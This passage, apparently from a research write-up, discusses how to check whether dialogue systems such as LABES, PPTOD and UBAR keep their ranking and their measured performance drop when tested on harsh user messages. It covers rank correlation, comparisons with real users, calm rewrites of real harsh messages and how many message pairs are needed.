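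Another check is whether several systems rank in the same order on real and rewritten messages. Kendall's τ works here too, but it needs enough systems. With only three, a random order would match the correct one one time in six. Systems with nearly equal scores should count as tied, because either could come out ahead by chance. For example, LABES and PPTOD both had a Combined score of 78.4 on the harsh rewrites.

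*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends a similar approach for whole conversations. Researchers can compare many agents with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. They should report whether the agents' ranking and main conclusions stay the same. For a harsh-user test, some of those people should be real customers, because paid participants may be no angrier than the simulated users.

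Agreement in ranking doesn't show that the size of the drop is right. To check the size, researchers can reverse the usual procedure and write a calm version of each real harsh message, keeping the request and the earlier conversation the same. They then give both versions to the system and judge only its next reply, since nobody knows how the customer would have answered a different one. The harsh message in each pair is then real, including its missing details and its complaint about an actual mistake.

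This test needs more messages than the classifier does. If the result differs between the two versions in 20% of pairs, the drop measured on 200 pairs has a standard error of 3.2 points. It would take about 360 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as UBAR's 6.6 points.
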